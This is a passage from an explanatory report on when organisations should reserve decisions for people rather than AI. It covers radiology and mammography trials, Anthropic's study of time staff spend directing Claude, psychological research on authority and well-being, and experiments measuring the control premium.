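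Agarwal and colleagues then used their data to simulate case-by-case deferral, in which the AI's prediction determines whether an X-ray goes to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who can see the prediction. They priced a radiologist's reading at 10 dollars and the AI's at nothing, and counted a false alarm as about half as bad as a missed diagnosis. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the best policy leaves nearly all cases to the AI if a missed diagnosis costs less than 100 dollars. If a missed diagnosis is costly enough, radiologists take part in 51% of cases, and in most of those they don't see the AI's prediction.

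They argue for giving each case to either the AI or a radiologist working alone. When the AI is confident, it does better alone than a radiologist who can see its prediction, and her time costs money. When the AI is unsure, the radiologist does better than it does, but seeing its prediction tends to mislead her. The most accurate version of the policy makes fewer errors than having unaided radiologists read every case, and it saves $4.90 a patient because the AI takes about half the cases.

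A hospital that reserved all these X-rays for radiologists would lose that saving and make more errors. It also couldn't get the same benefit from a fixed rule about subjects, because the policy depends on how confident the AI is about each patient. However, the result comes only from a simulation, and radiologists who knew they were getting just the cases the AI was unsure about might read them differently.

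The study also suggests that an organisation that reserves a decision for people cannot assume AI advice will help them. Advice made the hotel-review decisions much better but did not help the average radiologist. The library should therefore test whether its staff settle disputes better with the AI's opinion before paying them to read it.

### Breast screening with fewer readings

A Swedish trial called MASAI tested AI during live mammogram screening rather than on old records. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this standard procedure or to one in which an AI first scored each mammogram for risk from 1 to 10. Two radiologists then read the mammograms with the highest score, and one read the rest. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the riskier images.

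People still decided which women to call back for more tests, and at least one radiologist read every mammogram. The trial therefore tested AI advice together with a kind of deferral, in which the AI's output determines how much human attention a case receives. Hernström and colleagues reported the readings and the cancers found at screening in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025. Gommers and colleagues reported two years of follow-up in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

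| | Two radiologists, no AI | One or two radiologists with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings | 93 | 82 |
| Share of these cancers that screening caught | 73.8% | 80.5% |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and detection improved. Because screening can find more cancers by picking up harmless ones, the follow-up also counted the cancers that screening missed and that appeared before the next one. There were slightly fewer of these with AI. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial was large enough to rule out a big increase. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

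So a health service can keep a decision with people and still remove much of the human work around it, which greatly reduces the human's time in the formula. However, the saving is measured in readings rather than minutes, and a radiologist who reads alone may take longer over each image.

MASAI doesn't show how much the remaining reader helps or hurts screening, because no group of women had their mammograms read by AI alone. It also doesn't show that a second reader is useless, since the AI's marks may have made up for the missing reader. The AI gained some influence over the result without making the final decision. If it wrongly gives a cancer a low score, only one person has a chance to notice.

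The library could copy this for disputes by having two staff members hear the most serious cases and one hear the others. If the AI sorts the cases, someone should regularly check a sample of those it called minor.

### AI agents that wait for people

Anthropic's study of its own workforce, published in October 2026, found that around 80% of the time in interactive Claude sessions goes on waiting for human input, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. The figure covers sessions in which an employee directs Claude and excludes agents that run by themselves. Employees in these sessions give instructions, answer questions and check results, so the arrangement is mostly human review.

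If Claude never had to wait, such a session would finish in a fifth of the time. If Claude were infinitely fast but people worked at their current speed, it would still take 80% as long. Pistillo and colleagues cite the figure to support an argument, based on Amdahl's law, that each further step a company hands to AI speeds up its research by more than the last. The arithmetic is right for a single session, but it doesn't show how much is lost by waiting.

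An idle agent costs very little, and the employee it is waiting for may be doing something more valuable. Take a 10-hour session in which Claude works for two hours and waits for eight. During the wait, the employee spends one hour on this session and seven on other work. If her time is worth 60 euros an hour and nobody needs the result until tomorrow, her involvement costs 60 euros. If every hour of delay costs the firm another 20 euros, the total is 220 euros, even though Claude still waits 80% of the time.

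The percentage can even rise because people are getting more done. Someone who opens ten sessions instead of five will leave each one waiting longer, although the agents may finish more work in total. Anthropic's employees seem to run many sessions at once. A Russian news report on the study, *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), says that by August interactive agents were working six times as many hours as the employees directing them. Working time here means computing and tool use, whether or not they produced anything useful. If Claude was also waiting 80% of the time that month, there were about 30 hours of open sessions for each hour an employee worked.

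People's attention runs short in this arrangement. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* quotes one engineer describing "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". Financial Express reports an estimate that engineering and research employees would need 424 hours a week, apparently per person, to read everything their interactive sessions produced, though a week has only 168 hours. They clearly don't read it all, so the time they spend on review understates the time careful review would take.

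Managing the agents takes time too. Employees devoted 10% of their interactive sessions to building, monitoring and coordinating systems of agents in autumn 2025, and 22% in spring 2026. An organisation that counts only the time people spend on approvals will miss this work.

Even so, the number of code changes per engineer rose about fivefold between December 2025 and May 2026. The researchers also compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who didn't, and found that the adopters' output rose sharply. By their measures, AI-written code was no more likely than human-written code to be deleted or reversed later. But engineers who adopt agents early may already be more productive or have bigger projects, and more code isn't necessarily more valuable. Two of the four researchers are economists at Anthropic, and they warn that much of what the company does can't be copied across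 the economy.

Some of Claude's waiting is probably for decisions that an organisation would want people to make. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 coding sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. People who knew more about the subject got more work out of Claude per instruction. An expert may therefore delay the work less than a novice, even if both reserve the same decisions for themselves.

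Human involvement may also be worth more on difficult work. Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, told Axios (*Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse*, 2026) that Claude struggles most with the most complex tasks, which makes human direction more valuable. An hour spent waiting for a person saves money if that person then stops a useless project.

TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* reports that Anthropic also keeps sales calls and job interviews for people. This looks more like reservation than anything else in the study does, although a call is an activity rather than a decision. The 80% figure doesn't cover these calls and interviews.

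### How quickly the figures age

Recent papers can report results from older AI. Agarwal and colleagues revised their paper in August 2026, but the AI dates from 2019, and part of the experiment ran between January and May 2022, according to a trial registration (Agarwal, 2023, *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence*). The MASAI trial enrolled its patients in 2021 and 2022, and the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled had all appeared by mid-2023. Ju and Aral's agent made its pictures with DALL-E 3, an image generator from 2023, so the advantage that pairs of people had with images may already have disappeared.

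Estimates of how much time people spend reviewing AI agents' work can become badly outdated within months. Anthropic found that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on its own staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. People may have intervened less because the AI needed less help, or because they had become used to trusting it.

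Some findings should last longer than others. A measured gap between an AI and a person goes out of date as soon as somebody releases a better AI. The radiologists' habit of counting the same evidence twice is a human error, so a new AI won't correct it. The radiologists also have an advantage from knowing the patient's history. Agarwal and colleagues say that privacy law and practical obstacles make patient histories hard to use for training an AI. If a hospital overcame those obstacles, its radiologists could lose that advantage even if their skills stayed the same.

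Reserving the 15 monthly disputes for humans loses the library 75 euros a month. If the AI improves by 10 euros a case each year, the loss will be 225 euros a month after one year and 375 after two. If the library measured the loss only once, at the start, the actual loss after two years would be five times its estimate.

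## Why might holding authority improve well-being?

If the AI keeps improving, the library will give up more efficiency each year by reserving disputes for staff, which raises the question of what the staff gain. Psychologists offer three main explanations of how holding authority could make people happier or healthier, and these differ on how much authority is needed. Most of the evidence comes from nursing homes, classrooms and offices without AI, so applying it to reserved decisions involves some guesswork.

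### Three routes from authority to well-being

According to self-determination theory, which Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed from the 1970s onwards, people have three basic psychological needs. Autonomy is the need to feel that one's actions are one's own, competence is the need to feel effective, and relatedness is the need for meaningful contact with others. When work meets these needs, people do it because they enjoy it or think it matters, not just for the pay, and they tend to be happier.

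Autonomy in this sense means endorsing what you do, even if you rely on others. A librarian acts autonomously when she adopts the AI's suggestion because she agrees with it, but not when she has to plan events she thinks are pointless, even though nobody overrules her.

A person's reason for doing the work also matters. *Practice With Less AI Makes Perfect* (2024), an experiment on training people for factory work with AI, cites a meta-analysis in which enjoying the work was the strongest predictor of well-being, while finding it meaningful was the strongest predictor of performance. Planning the events programme should therefore improve staff well-being more than settling disputes, which hardly anybody enjoys, though staff may try hard to settle disputes well if they find that work meaningful. Reserving decisions may also protect relatedness. Lee and colleagues found in interviews that AI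 systems that directed people's work displaced the social arrangements through which workers had negotiated and learned it.

Holding authority may also improve well-being by increasing perceived control, a person's belief that her choices affect what happens. Around 1970, David Glass and Jerome Singer played people bursts of loud noise while they worked. Some had a button that would stop the noise, though the researchers asked them to press it only if they had to. Most never did, yet afterwards they persisted longer with unsolvable puzzles than people who had heard the same noise without a button. A right to decide may therefore help even people who rarely use it. A librarian who usually accepts the AI's programme could still feel better for knowing that she can reject it.

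The uncomfortable implication is that a fake button would work just as well, as long as people believed it was real. An employer could get some of the benefit by giving staff formal authority and making sure they never use it.

The third route is the job demand-control model, which the sociologist Robert Karasek published in 1979. Karasek argued that demanding work is most harmful when people have little decision latitude, meaning authority over their work and the chance to use their skills. Demands put a person on edge, and latitude lets her do something about them. A simple version of the model is:

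strain = *aD* − *bL* − *cDL*

*D* is the level of demands, *L* is latitude, and *a*, *b* and *c* are positive numbers. An extra unit of latitude reduces strain by *b* + *cD*, so it helps most where demands are highest. On this account, the bank staff whom Lee and colleagues interviewed are in a bad position, because they have to face disappointed customers but can't change the decision.

The last term of the formula, the idea that control matters more when demands are high, is doubtful. Häusser and colleagues reviewed 83 studies of the model in 2010 and found very weak support for this idea, although in large enough samples high demands and low control were almost always associated with worse general well-being. Support for the idea was stronger when the control concerned the same part of the job as the demands. For example, authority over the events programme may do little for a librarian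 whose main demands come from the front desk.

The three theories give different answers to some practical questions about a reserved domain.

| Theory | Is a small domain enough? | Must the stakes be real? | Must she be good at the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-determination | Yes, if she thinks of the decision as hers | It has to matter to her, though perhaps to nobody else | Yes, because repeated failure frustrates the need for competence |
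| Perceived control | Yes, if it covers something she cares about | She has to believe they are | Not very, as long as results respond to what she does |
| Demand-control | Only if it includes the demands that strain her | Yes, her choices have to change what she faces | Good enough to use her latitude to cope |

The theories differ most clearly on trivial choices. If deciding small things makes people much happier, perceived control or self-determination theory explains this better than Karasek's model, since small choices barely change the demands on people.

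### Plants, film nights and coloured pens

The closest early parallel to a reserved domain is an experiment that Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin ran in a Connecticut nursing home and published in 1976. They studied 91 residents on two floors and chose at random which floor got which treatment.

On one floor, the administrator told the 47 residents that they were responsible for themselves, including how they arranged their rooms and spent their time. He offered each of them a choice of plant to look after, and let them decide whether to see a film and on which of two evenings. On the other floor, he told the 44 residents that it was the staff's job to make them happy. The staff handed each of them a plant, which the nurses watered, and told them which evening they would see the film.

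Three weeks later, the residents with choices said they were happier and more active. Nurses who didn't know the study's purpose also rated the residents. On the combined ratings, 93% of those with choices had improved, compared with 21% of the others.

The choices were small, which counts against the view that only substantial authority helps. But the administrator's talk covered most of the residents' daily lives, so being told they were in charge may have mattered more than the plant. Each treatment was also given to only one floor, so a cheerful new nurse on either floor could have produced a similar difference.

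Rodin and Langer returned 18 months later and found that seven of the 47 residents with choices had died (15%), compared with 13 of the other 44 (30%). They first reported this difference as significant at the 1% level, but published a correction in 1978 because they had miscalculated the test. Textbooks still repeat the claim that giving old people a plant to care for can halve their risk of death. By a standard calculation, a gap this large would occur about 9% of the time if the treatment made no difference. Even this calculation assumes that the deaths were independent, although residents on one floor share nurses and infections.

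Richard Schulz ran a related experiment at about the same time, in which students visited nursing-home residents. Some residents controlled when the visits happened and how long they lasted. Others received similar visits and knew about them in advance, and a third group got them unannounced. The first two groups did equally well, and better than the third, so knowing about the visits in advance helped as much as controlling them. After the visits ended, both of those groups declined, while the residents who had never had control or warning did not. For the library, this suggests setting boundaries that staff can rely on, and not reserving a decision for them for a year and then taking it away.

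Later researchers tested variations of the Langer and Rodin experiment. Banziger and Roush (1983) gave residents responsibility for a bird feeder and reported improved well-being. Knight, Haslam and Haslam (2010) studied 27 people who were moving into a new care home in Britain. One group decided together how to decorate their shared rooms, while staff decided for the other. The group that decided reported greater well-being, felt closer to the staff and other residents, and used the shared rooms more. All these studies were small, and in the last one the benefit may have come from working with other people as much as from having authority. The later studies make the original result more believable but don't show how large the effect is.

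Patall, Cooper and Robinson (2008) combined 41 studies of choice, many of them with children or students. Giving people a choice increased their intrinsic motivation, or willingness to do a task for its own sake, by about 0.3 standard deviations. It also increased their effort, performance and sense of competence. The effect was larger for choices that made no difference to the task, such as what colour of pen to use, than for choices between tasks. It was also larger when people made two to four choices in a row than when they made a single choice or more than four.

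These results support reserving a small domain of decisions for humans, and they suggest that the stakes needn't be high. But they mostly concern how motivated people felt soon after a brief task, and people who enjoy making a minor choice once may not enjoy making it every day for years. Patall and colleagues also found a larger effect when the people denied a choice were most obviously controlled. So some of the apparent benefit of choosing may come from avoiding the harm of having someone visibly choose for you. If so, staff who watch an AI take over decisions they used to make will suffer more than new staff who never made them, and reserving a decision will mostly prevent a loss of well-being.

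### Job control and heart disease

The Whitehall II study followed 10,308 British civil servants from the mid-1980s. All had office jobs in London, but they differed in how much control they had over their work. Bosma, Marmot and colleagues reported in 1997 that those with little control were more likely to develop heart disease over about five years. Civil servants who reported low control on two occasions, three years apart, had nearly twice the odds of developing it as those who reported high control both times (odds ratio 1.93, 95% confidence interval 1.34 to 2.77).

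Unhappy people might describe their jobs as more restrictive than they are, so the researchers also had personnel managers rate how much control each job allowed. People in jobs that the managers rated as low in control also had more heart disease. Job demands did not predict heart disease, which fits the formula's *b* better than its *a* or *c*.

The main difficulty is confounding. Junior civil servants had less control than senior ones, but they also had less money, were more likely to smoke, and had often grown up poorer. Bosma and colleagues adjusted for employment grade and the usual risk factors, and the association remained. But adjustment can only remove the differences that researchers measure well, and a person's grade at 45 is a poor measure of their childhood circumstances.

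Another difficulty is that some of the heart disease in the study was self-reported chest pain, which can be misleading. In a study of Scottish men by Macleod and colleagues (2002), men who reported more stress also reported more chest pain, but they had no more heart disease on objective measures.

A much larger analysis, also observational, found a weaker link. Kivimäki and colleagues (2012) pooled data on nearly 200,000 people from 13 European studies, including Whitehall II. People with job strain, the combination of high demands and low control, were 23% more likely to develop heart disease than people without it.

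Giving workers more control and observing the effects would be more informative. Egan and colleagues (2007) reviewed 18 studies of workplaces that had tried this. Eleven reported some improvement in health, mostly mental health, but none had assigned workers at random. In two of the workplaces, management gave employees more say while also making people redundant, and their health got worse. Reserving a few decisions for the remaining staff therefore probably won't do much for their well-being if an AI is replacing their colleagues.

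The civil servants in Whitehall II with high job control also had it all day, over most of their work. The study therefore gives little reason to think that authority over ten events a month would protect anyone against heart disease.

### When choosing makes people feel worse

More choice isn't always pleasant, and psychologists call the problem of having too much of it choice overload. In an experiment by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (2000), 30% of the shoppers who stopped at a display of six jams bought one, but only 3% of those who stopped at a display of 24 did.

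Meta-analyses of choice overload have reached different conclusions. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) combined 50 experiments and found an average effect close to zero. Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015) analysed 99 results and argued that overload depends on the circumstances. In their analysis, it appeared when the options were hard to compare, the choice itself was difficult (because of time pressure, for instance), or people didn't know what they wanted. It also depended on whether people meant to choose something or only to browse. The two analyses are compatible, because an average near zero can include experiments in which a larger choice helped and others in which it did harm. But many explanations can fit scattered results after the fact, so new experiments are needed to confirm the pattern.

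These experiments vary how many options people have, whereas reserving a decision changes who chooses. They still matter to the library because an AI can find 300 performers in a second. The long list is useful if the librarian knows she wants something for teenagers. If she has no idea what she wants, she may want the AI to cut the list to five, which would make her evening easier but give the AI more of the real authority.

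The quality of the options probably matters more than their number. Botti and Iyengar (2004) compared people who chose an item with people who received one that somebody else had picked. The choosers were more satisfied when the options were attractive and less satisfied when all the options were unattractive, although people expected to prefer choosing in both cases.

Botti, Orfali and Iyengar (2009) interviewed American and French parents whose newborns had died after doctors withdrew life support. In the American hospitals the parents had made the decision, while in France the doctors had made it unless the parents objected. The American parents expressed more guilt and doubt, and kept thinking about what might have happened if they had chosen differently. The French parents were more likely to believe that nothing else could have been done.

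The two countries differ in much more than who decides, including how doctors talk to families, so we can't tell from the interviews alone whether making the decision caused the guilt. Botti and colleagues therefore also ran experiments in which volunteers imagined being such a parent. Volunteers who had to decide felt worse than those who read that the doctors had decided, and felt more responsible for the death even when the outcome was the same.

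Yet people who found the choice painful were still reluctant to give it up. Wanting authority, or being willing to pay for it, is therefore poor evidence that having it makes a person happier. The next section examines willingness to pay.

### When should authority help?

We can put these findings together in a rough formula for how a decision affects the person who makes it, compared with having the AI make it:

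Effect on her = *v* + *pg* − (1 − *p*)*r* − *d*

Here *v* is what she gains from the decision being hers, whatever the outcome. The decision turns out well with probability *p*. She feels satisfaction *g* if it does and regret *r* if it doesn't. The strain of deciding is *d*. Autonomy and perceived control contribute to *v*, and competence raises *p*. The formula leaves out Karasek's point that authority can reduce the strain of other work.

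Holding the decision is good for her overall if:

*p* > (*r* + *d* − *v*) / (*g* + *r*)

The points in this table are invented.

| Decision | *v* | *g* | *r* | *d* | How often it must turn out well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking an event | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 20% of the time |
| Banning a member, alone | 1 | 1 | 10 | 3 | Never worth it to her |
| Banning a member, with a colleague | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1.5 | 92% of the time |

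The librarian can be quite bad at booking events and still be happier for doing it. But for a ban that she decides alone, the formula gives a break-even *p* of 109%, so holding the decision makes her feel worse even if she never gets one wrong. Practice would raise *p*, but never above 100%. Sharing the decision could help more, because it halves her regret and strain in this example.

The earlier loss calculation included a benefit to staff of 200 euros a month from having authority over disputes. If staff feel about bans as assumed in this table, that figure should be negative. The library might still be right to reserve disputes for the members' sake, but doing so would leave its staff worse off. It could pay them for this or give them time to recover afterwards.

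An AI may also change *r*. Suppose the librarian rejects the AI's recommendation, and her event draws six people. Without an AI, she could tell herself that it was a wet night and nobody could have done better. With the AI's forecast of 40 on file, she and her manager can compare her choice with it. If she had agreed with the AI and the event flopped, the same record could comfort her. She therefore has a private reason to follow the recommendation, whether or not it's any good. If the library wants her to benefit from holding the decision, it could avoid recording the AI's preference when a decision is largely a matter of taste.

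### Control over decisions made with AI

One study from before modern AI tested something like a reserved domain in a factory. Parker and Grote (2020), in *Automation, Algorithms, and Beyond*, describe research by Wall and colleagues on computer-controlled manufacturing machines. Operators either had the authority to deal with problems themselves or watched the machines and left problems to specialists. Operator well-being and machine performance were both higher when operators dealt with the problems, especially where the machines were unpredictable. Their authority covered the most troublesome part of the job, in line with the demand-control model.

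Parker and Grote also distinguish control over the work itself from control over when and where people do it. The library gives its staff control over the work when it reserves decisions about the events programme for them, but it takes away some of their control over when and where they work when the AI draws up the rosters. A librarian with small children might gladly give up a say in the events programme for more say in the roster.

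Surveys of newer technology have produced mixed results. *Industry 4.0 and the Job Quality and Well-Being of Manufacturing Workers* (Adeniji, Boxall and Cheung, 2026) found that workers who used more digital manufacturing technology were also more involved in decisions, and that this involvement was associated with better jobs. *Robots, meaning, and self-determination* (Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev, 2024) studied industrial robots in Europe and found that workers in industries with more robots reported less autonomy and less meaningful work. The findings may differ because the studies covered different technologies, and perhaps different kinds of managers.

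We cannot infer from either result what would happen if an employer reserved a decision for its workers. Adeniji and colleagues collected their data in 2020 and used structural equation modelling, which estimates several relationships at once but relies on the researchers' assumptions about what causes what. Firms that already listen to their workers may also be more likely to buy new technology. Nikolova and colleagues used a statistical method intended to isolate the effect of robots, but robots change many things about a job besides who makes the decisions.

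Espinal Maya (2026) makes a much stronger claim in *From Automation to Augmentation*, a review of research on workplaces in "Society 5.0" (a Japanese government term for a society that builds technology around people). According to the review, a study of manufacturing with AI found that "decision control" was the "single strongest predictor" of workers' psychological well-being. Decision control here means a worker's perceived ability to influence decisions that involve AI. If this claim were right, it would be the best evidence available for reserving decisions for humans.

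The review cites Parker and Grote for the finding, but their article is a research agenda that discusses other people's studies and argues that employers should consider job design when they introduce technology. The finding most likely comes from *Safeguarding worker psychosocial well-being in the age of AI* (Passalacqua, Pellerin and colleagues, 2025), which reports a laboratory experiment on a replica of a manufacturing line. The review doesn't include this paper in its references.

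*Practice With Less AI Makes Perfect* appears to report the same experiment and describes the method in more detail. The 102 participants were students who played the last worker on a line that made snowshoes. They checked 30 nearly finished snowshoes, six of which had faults, and completed the good ones. The researchers assigned each student at random to one of three conditions:

- no AI
- an AI that decided whether each snowshoe was faulty
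- an AI that suggested an answer and left the decision to the student

Students whose AI made the decisions reported less autonomy and were less motivated by interest in the task or a sense that it mattered. Passalacqua and colleagues conclude that automating some decisions can support people's motivation and sense of meaning, but that these benefits can shrink once the AI takes over too much. They recommend systems in which a worker confirms or overrides the AI. In the version they tested, the AI gave advice and the student had the final say.

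Because students were randomly assigned, the differences between the groups were probably caused by the conditions they worked under. But authority may not be the cause, because the two AIs also differed in accuracy. The AI that made the decisions was always right, while the one that gave advice missed one of the six faults, and the researchers told students in advance that it was 83% reliable. Those students therefore had a reason to look closely at each snowshoe, as well as the right to decide. Someone with the final say over a perfect AI might feel no more autonomous than someone without the final say, because overruling the AI would always be a mistake.

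The experiment also can't support the claim that decision control is the strongest predictor of well-being. To show that, researchers would have to compare decision control with other influences, such as pay, workload and colleagues. The task involved only 30 snowshoes, which is too short to show how people feel after a year in the job. A better test of authority would give two groups the same imperfect AI and let only one group overrule it.

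## What will people give up to keep a decision?

A librarian who values choosing the events should be willing to give something up for it. Economists call this the control premium, the expected payoff a person gives up to make a decision rather than have it made for her. In principle, it is better evidence than the surveys of workers, who could ask for more human involvement without giving anything up. But it is hard to measure, because people who keep a decision usually expect a better result too.

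### Separating the decision from its results

Suppose the town offers the librarian 50 euros a month to let the AI take over the events programme, and she refuses. She may value choosing the events herself, but she may also think the AI would choose badly, or dislike the risk of using a system she hasn't tried. Her refusal doesn't show how much each reason matters.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013; final version in *Econometrica*, 2014) isolated the value of the decision itself in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*. In their experiment, mostly with students in Zurich, a "principal" had the right to run a project and could hand it to another participant, the "agent". Whoever ran the project chose between two versions, one usually better for the principal and the other for the agent. That person also chose an effort level from 0 to 100, which was the percentage chance of success, and paid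 for the effort.

The experiment had three steps:

1. The principal stated the minimum effort at which she would delegate. If the agent had privately chosen at least that much effort, he got the decision, and otherwise she kept it.
2. The researchers turned her choices into two lotteries. The control lottery had the chances and payoffs she would face if she ran the project herself. The delegation lottery had those she would face if the agent made exactly the minimum effort and picked the version he preferred.
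3. Later, she saw both lotteries among 20, in random order, with no mention of projects or agents. For each one, she stated the smallest certain sum she would accept instead of playing it.

In step 1, her best answer was the effort at which she would be equally happy to keep the decision or delegate it. If she set the minimum higher, she might keep a decision she would rather have delegated, and if she set it lower, she might lose one she would rather have kept. The agent never saw her minimum, so she couldn't use it to make him work harder. She also had no reason to misstate her price in step 3, because a computer drew a sum at random and paid it to her if it was at least her price; otherwise she played the lottery.

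Her minimum made the two lotteries equally attractive when one of them came with the decision. If she later puts a higher price on the delegation lottery, when neither comes with a decision, the difference is what the decision was worth to her:

control premium = value of delegation lottery − value of control lottery

In one of the experiment's ten games, for example, a successful project pays the principal 220 points if it is the version she prefers and 190 if it is the version the agent prefers. A failed project pays her 100. An effort of *e* costs *e*²/100 points, so her most profitable effort is 60, which costs her 36 points.

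| What happens | Chance of success | Her payoff if it succeeds | Her payoff if it fails | Her average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She keeps the decision | 60% | 184 | 64 | 136 |
| She delegates to an agent who makes an effort of 40 | 40% | 190 | 100 | 136 |
| She delegates to an agent who makes an effort of 65 | 65% | 190 | 100 | 158.5 |

If she cared only about her average payoff, she would delegate to any agent who made an effort of at least 40. If she instead insists on 65, she is treating 136 points with the decision as equal to 158.5 points without it, a premium of 22.5 points, or 16.5%. Most people also care about risk, so the researchers asked participants to price the lotteries instead of calculating averages.

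### How large is the premium?

On average, the 69 principals valued the delegation lotteries 16.7% more than the control lotteries. This premium varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 15.6 percentage points. It was positive for 83% and negative for 16%, so about one in six seemed to prefer not having the decision. Principals with a high premium in one game tended to have a high premium in the others, though the relationship was only moderately strong.

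The premium is smaller if we compare average payoffs instead of the prices people put on the lotteries. The delegation lotteries paid 7.1% more on average, and this figure fits the definition of a control premium as expected payoff given up. The gap between the two figures probably reflects the extra risk that people often accepted when they kept the decision. In the example, a principal who keeps the decision pays for her effort even if the project fails, which leaves her with 64 points instead of 100.

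When Bartling and colleagues doubled all the payoffs, the premium in points roughly doubled. They infer that the premium could be substantial for important decisions. However, 100 points were worth only 6 Swiss francs and no project paid more than about 34 francs, so this is weak evidence about decisions worth thousands.

The premium was lower when the principal's and agent's interests conflicted more. It excludes the benefit of getting the result you want, which matters most when the other person wants something different. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people find it unpleasant to decide at someone else's expense. They also cite an experiment in which some people handed over the choice between a fair and an unfair division of money, although they had no material reason to. Library staff might therefore give up more to keep decisions about the events programme than to keep decisions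 about banning members.

The researchers tested several other explanations. People who were more averse to losses did not have higher premiums. Most people also did not seem to think that being personally involved would bring them luck, since 91% would pay nothing to roll the dice that determined their own payoffs.

The most serious remaining worry is that some principals may have treated the minimum effort as an opening bid in a negotiation and asked for too much, which would look like a control premium. Principals had to answer test questions correctly before starting, and could revise their choices after seeing the consequences. When the most profitable minimum rose by one point, they raised theirs by 0.74 points on average. They clearly responded to the payoffs, but they could still have asked for too much every time.

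Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, repeated the experiment in Cologne and found an average premium of 17.0% among individuals, almost the same as in Zurich. They also had 30 teams of two act as principals, and the teams' average premium was 17.6%.

The premium was 38.7% in the nine teams where at least one member said afterwards that they had felt excluded or had given up at some point, compared with 8.6% in the other 21. Conflict might make people less willing to give up a decision, or worse at working out when to delegate. Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2023) call this part of their analysis exploratory, and nine teams are too few to support a firm conclusion.

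### Betting on yourself

In a simpler test, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014, *The Control Premium*) let people bet either that they would answer a quiz question correctly or that a partner would answer a different question correctly. Participants also estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Given those estimates, people who cared only about expected winnings would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time. Participants did so 65% of the time, according to the entry *control premium* in an online guide to behavioural economics, and the average participant was willing to give up 8% to 15% of expected earnings to stay in control.

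The comparison uses people's own estimates, so it accounts for overconfidence. Someone who wrongly believes she knows more than her partner has a financial reason to bet on herself, so that bet doesn't count towards the premium. But betting on your own quiz answer only loosely resembles having a right to decide. The bets show that people like their pay to depend on what they do themselves, even when they expect to earn less.

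### What are people paying for?

People might pay to keep a decision for at least four reasons:

- freedom, or having a choice
- power over somebody else's outcome
- self-reliance, or carrying out their own decision
- freedom from interference, so that nobody else decides for them

The betting experiment counts against power as the main reason. Neri and Rommeswinkel (2014) point out in *Decision Rights* that people who bet on themselves didn't affect their partner's pay.

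Neri and Rommeswinkel ran an experiment in which one player in each pair bid for the right to choose a card. In a typical round, a card that suited him paid 75 points and one that didn't paid 25. If he won the right to choose, he could always get 75. If he lost, his partner chose the card that suited her, which suited him half the time, so he got 50 on average. Winning was therefore worth 25 points to someone who didn't mind risk. A cautious person would bid more, so the researchers measured each player's attitude to risk with a set of lotteries. Even after allowing for this, players overbid by about a fifth of the gap between the high and low payoffs.

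To find out why, the researchers changed what winning gave the player. In some rounds, his choice also affected his partner's pay, but he didn't bid more for this power. In another version, the winner had only one card to pick, which always paid him the higher amount. Winning gave him no freedom of choice, but it stopped his partner from deciding for him. Players overbid by about as much as before. Neri and Rommeswinkel conclude that most people pay to avoid interference.

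Only 31 people bid in the version with one card, so a modest preference for choosing could have gone undetected. The players also never knew which card their partner preferred, which may have made power less satisfying. The researchers calculated the premium by comparing bids with answers about lotteries, so it would include the effect of any other difference between the two tasks, such as the pleasure of winning an auction.

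Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, came to a different conclusion. They used the Zurich method with 274 principals in France and Japan, but varied who would decide if the principal didn't. This agent was either a person, a computer program acting for a person who received the payoff, or a program acting for nobody. The table shows the average premium in points, adjusted for differences between the participants. In France, 40 points were worth one euro.

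| Who would decide instead | Premium in France | Premium in Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 41 | 19 |
| A program acting for another person | 42 | 31 |
| A program with nobody behind it | 37 | 41 |

In the bottom row, nobody else can interfere and the principal has no power over anyone, yet people gave up about as much as in the Zurich experiment or more. Ferreira and colleagues attribute this to self-reliance. If people also gave something up for power, the middle row should be higher than the bottom one. If they did so to avoid another person's interference, the top row should be higher than the middle one. The researchers found no significant sign of either motive. In Japan, people gave up less than half as much to keep the decision from a person as from a program with nobody behind it.

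One possible reason the two experiments disagree is the order of events. In the Zurich method, the principal chooses her version of the project and her effort before she learns who will decide, so her plan is wasted if she loses the decision. In the card game, players chose a card only after winning. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that the wish to carry out a decision you have already made may crowd out the wish for independence. If so, the librarian would mind losing the events programme more after planning it than before.

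This disagreement matters for AI. If people mainly dislike other people interfering, they may mind less when an AI takes over a decision than when a colleague does, unless they see the AI as acting for their employer. But if they mainly want to carry out their own decisions, it makes little difference whether a colleague or an AI takes over.

### When the alternative is an algorithm

The programs in France and Japan picked their effort level at random, so they were not AI in any useful sense. In extra tests, Ferreira and colleagues found no sign that people were paying to avoid randomness. Still, a librarian who hands her events programme to an AI can look at the AI's record, and might be more willing to let it decide than a program that chooses at random.

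In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) tested how willing people are to use algorithms that forecast better than people but still make mistakes. Participants, who earned more for accurate forecasts, chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm built by experts. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. This was true even when they could make only very small changes.

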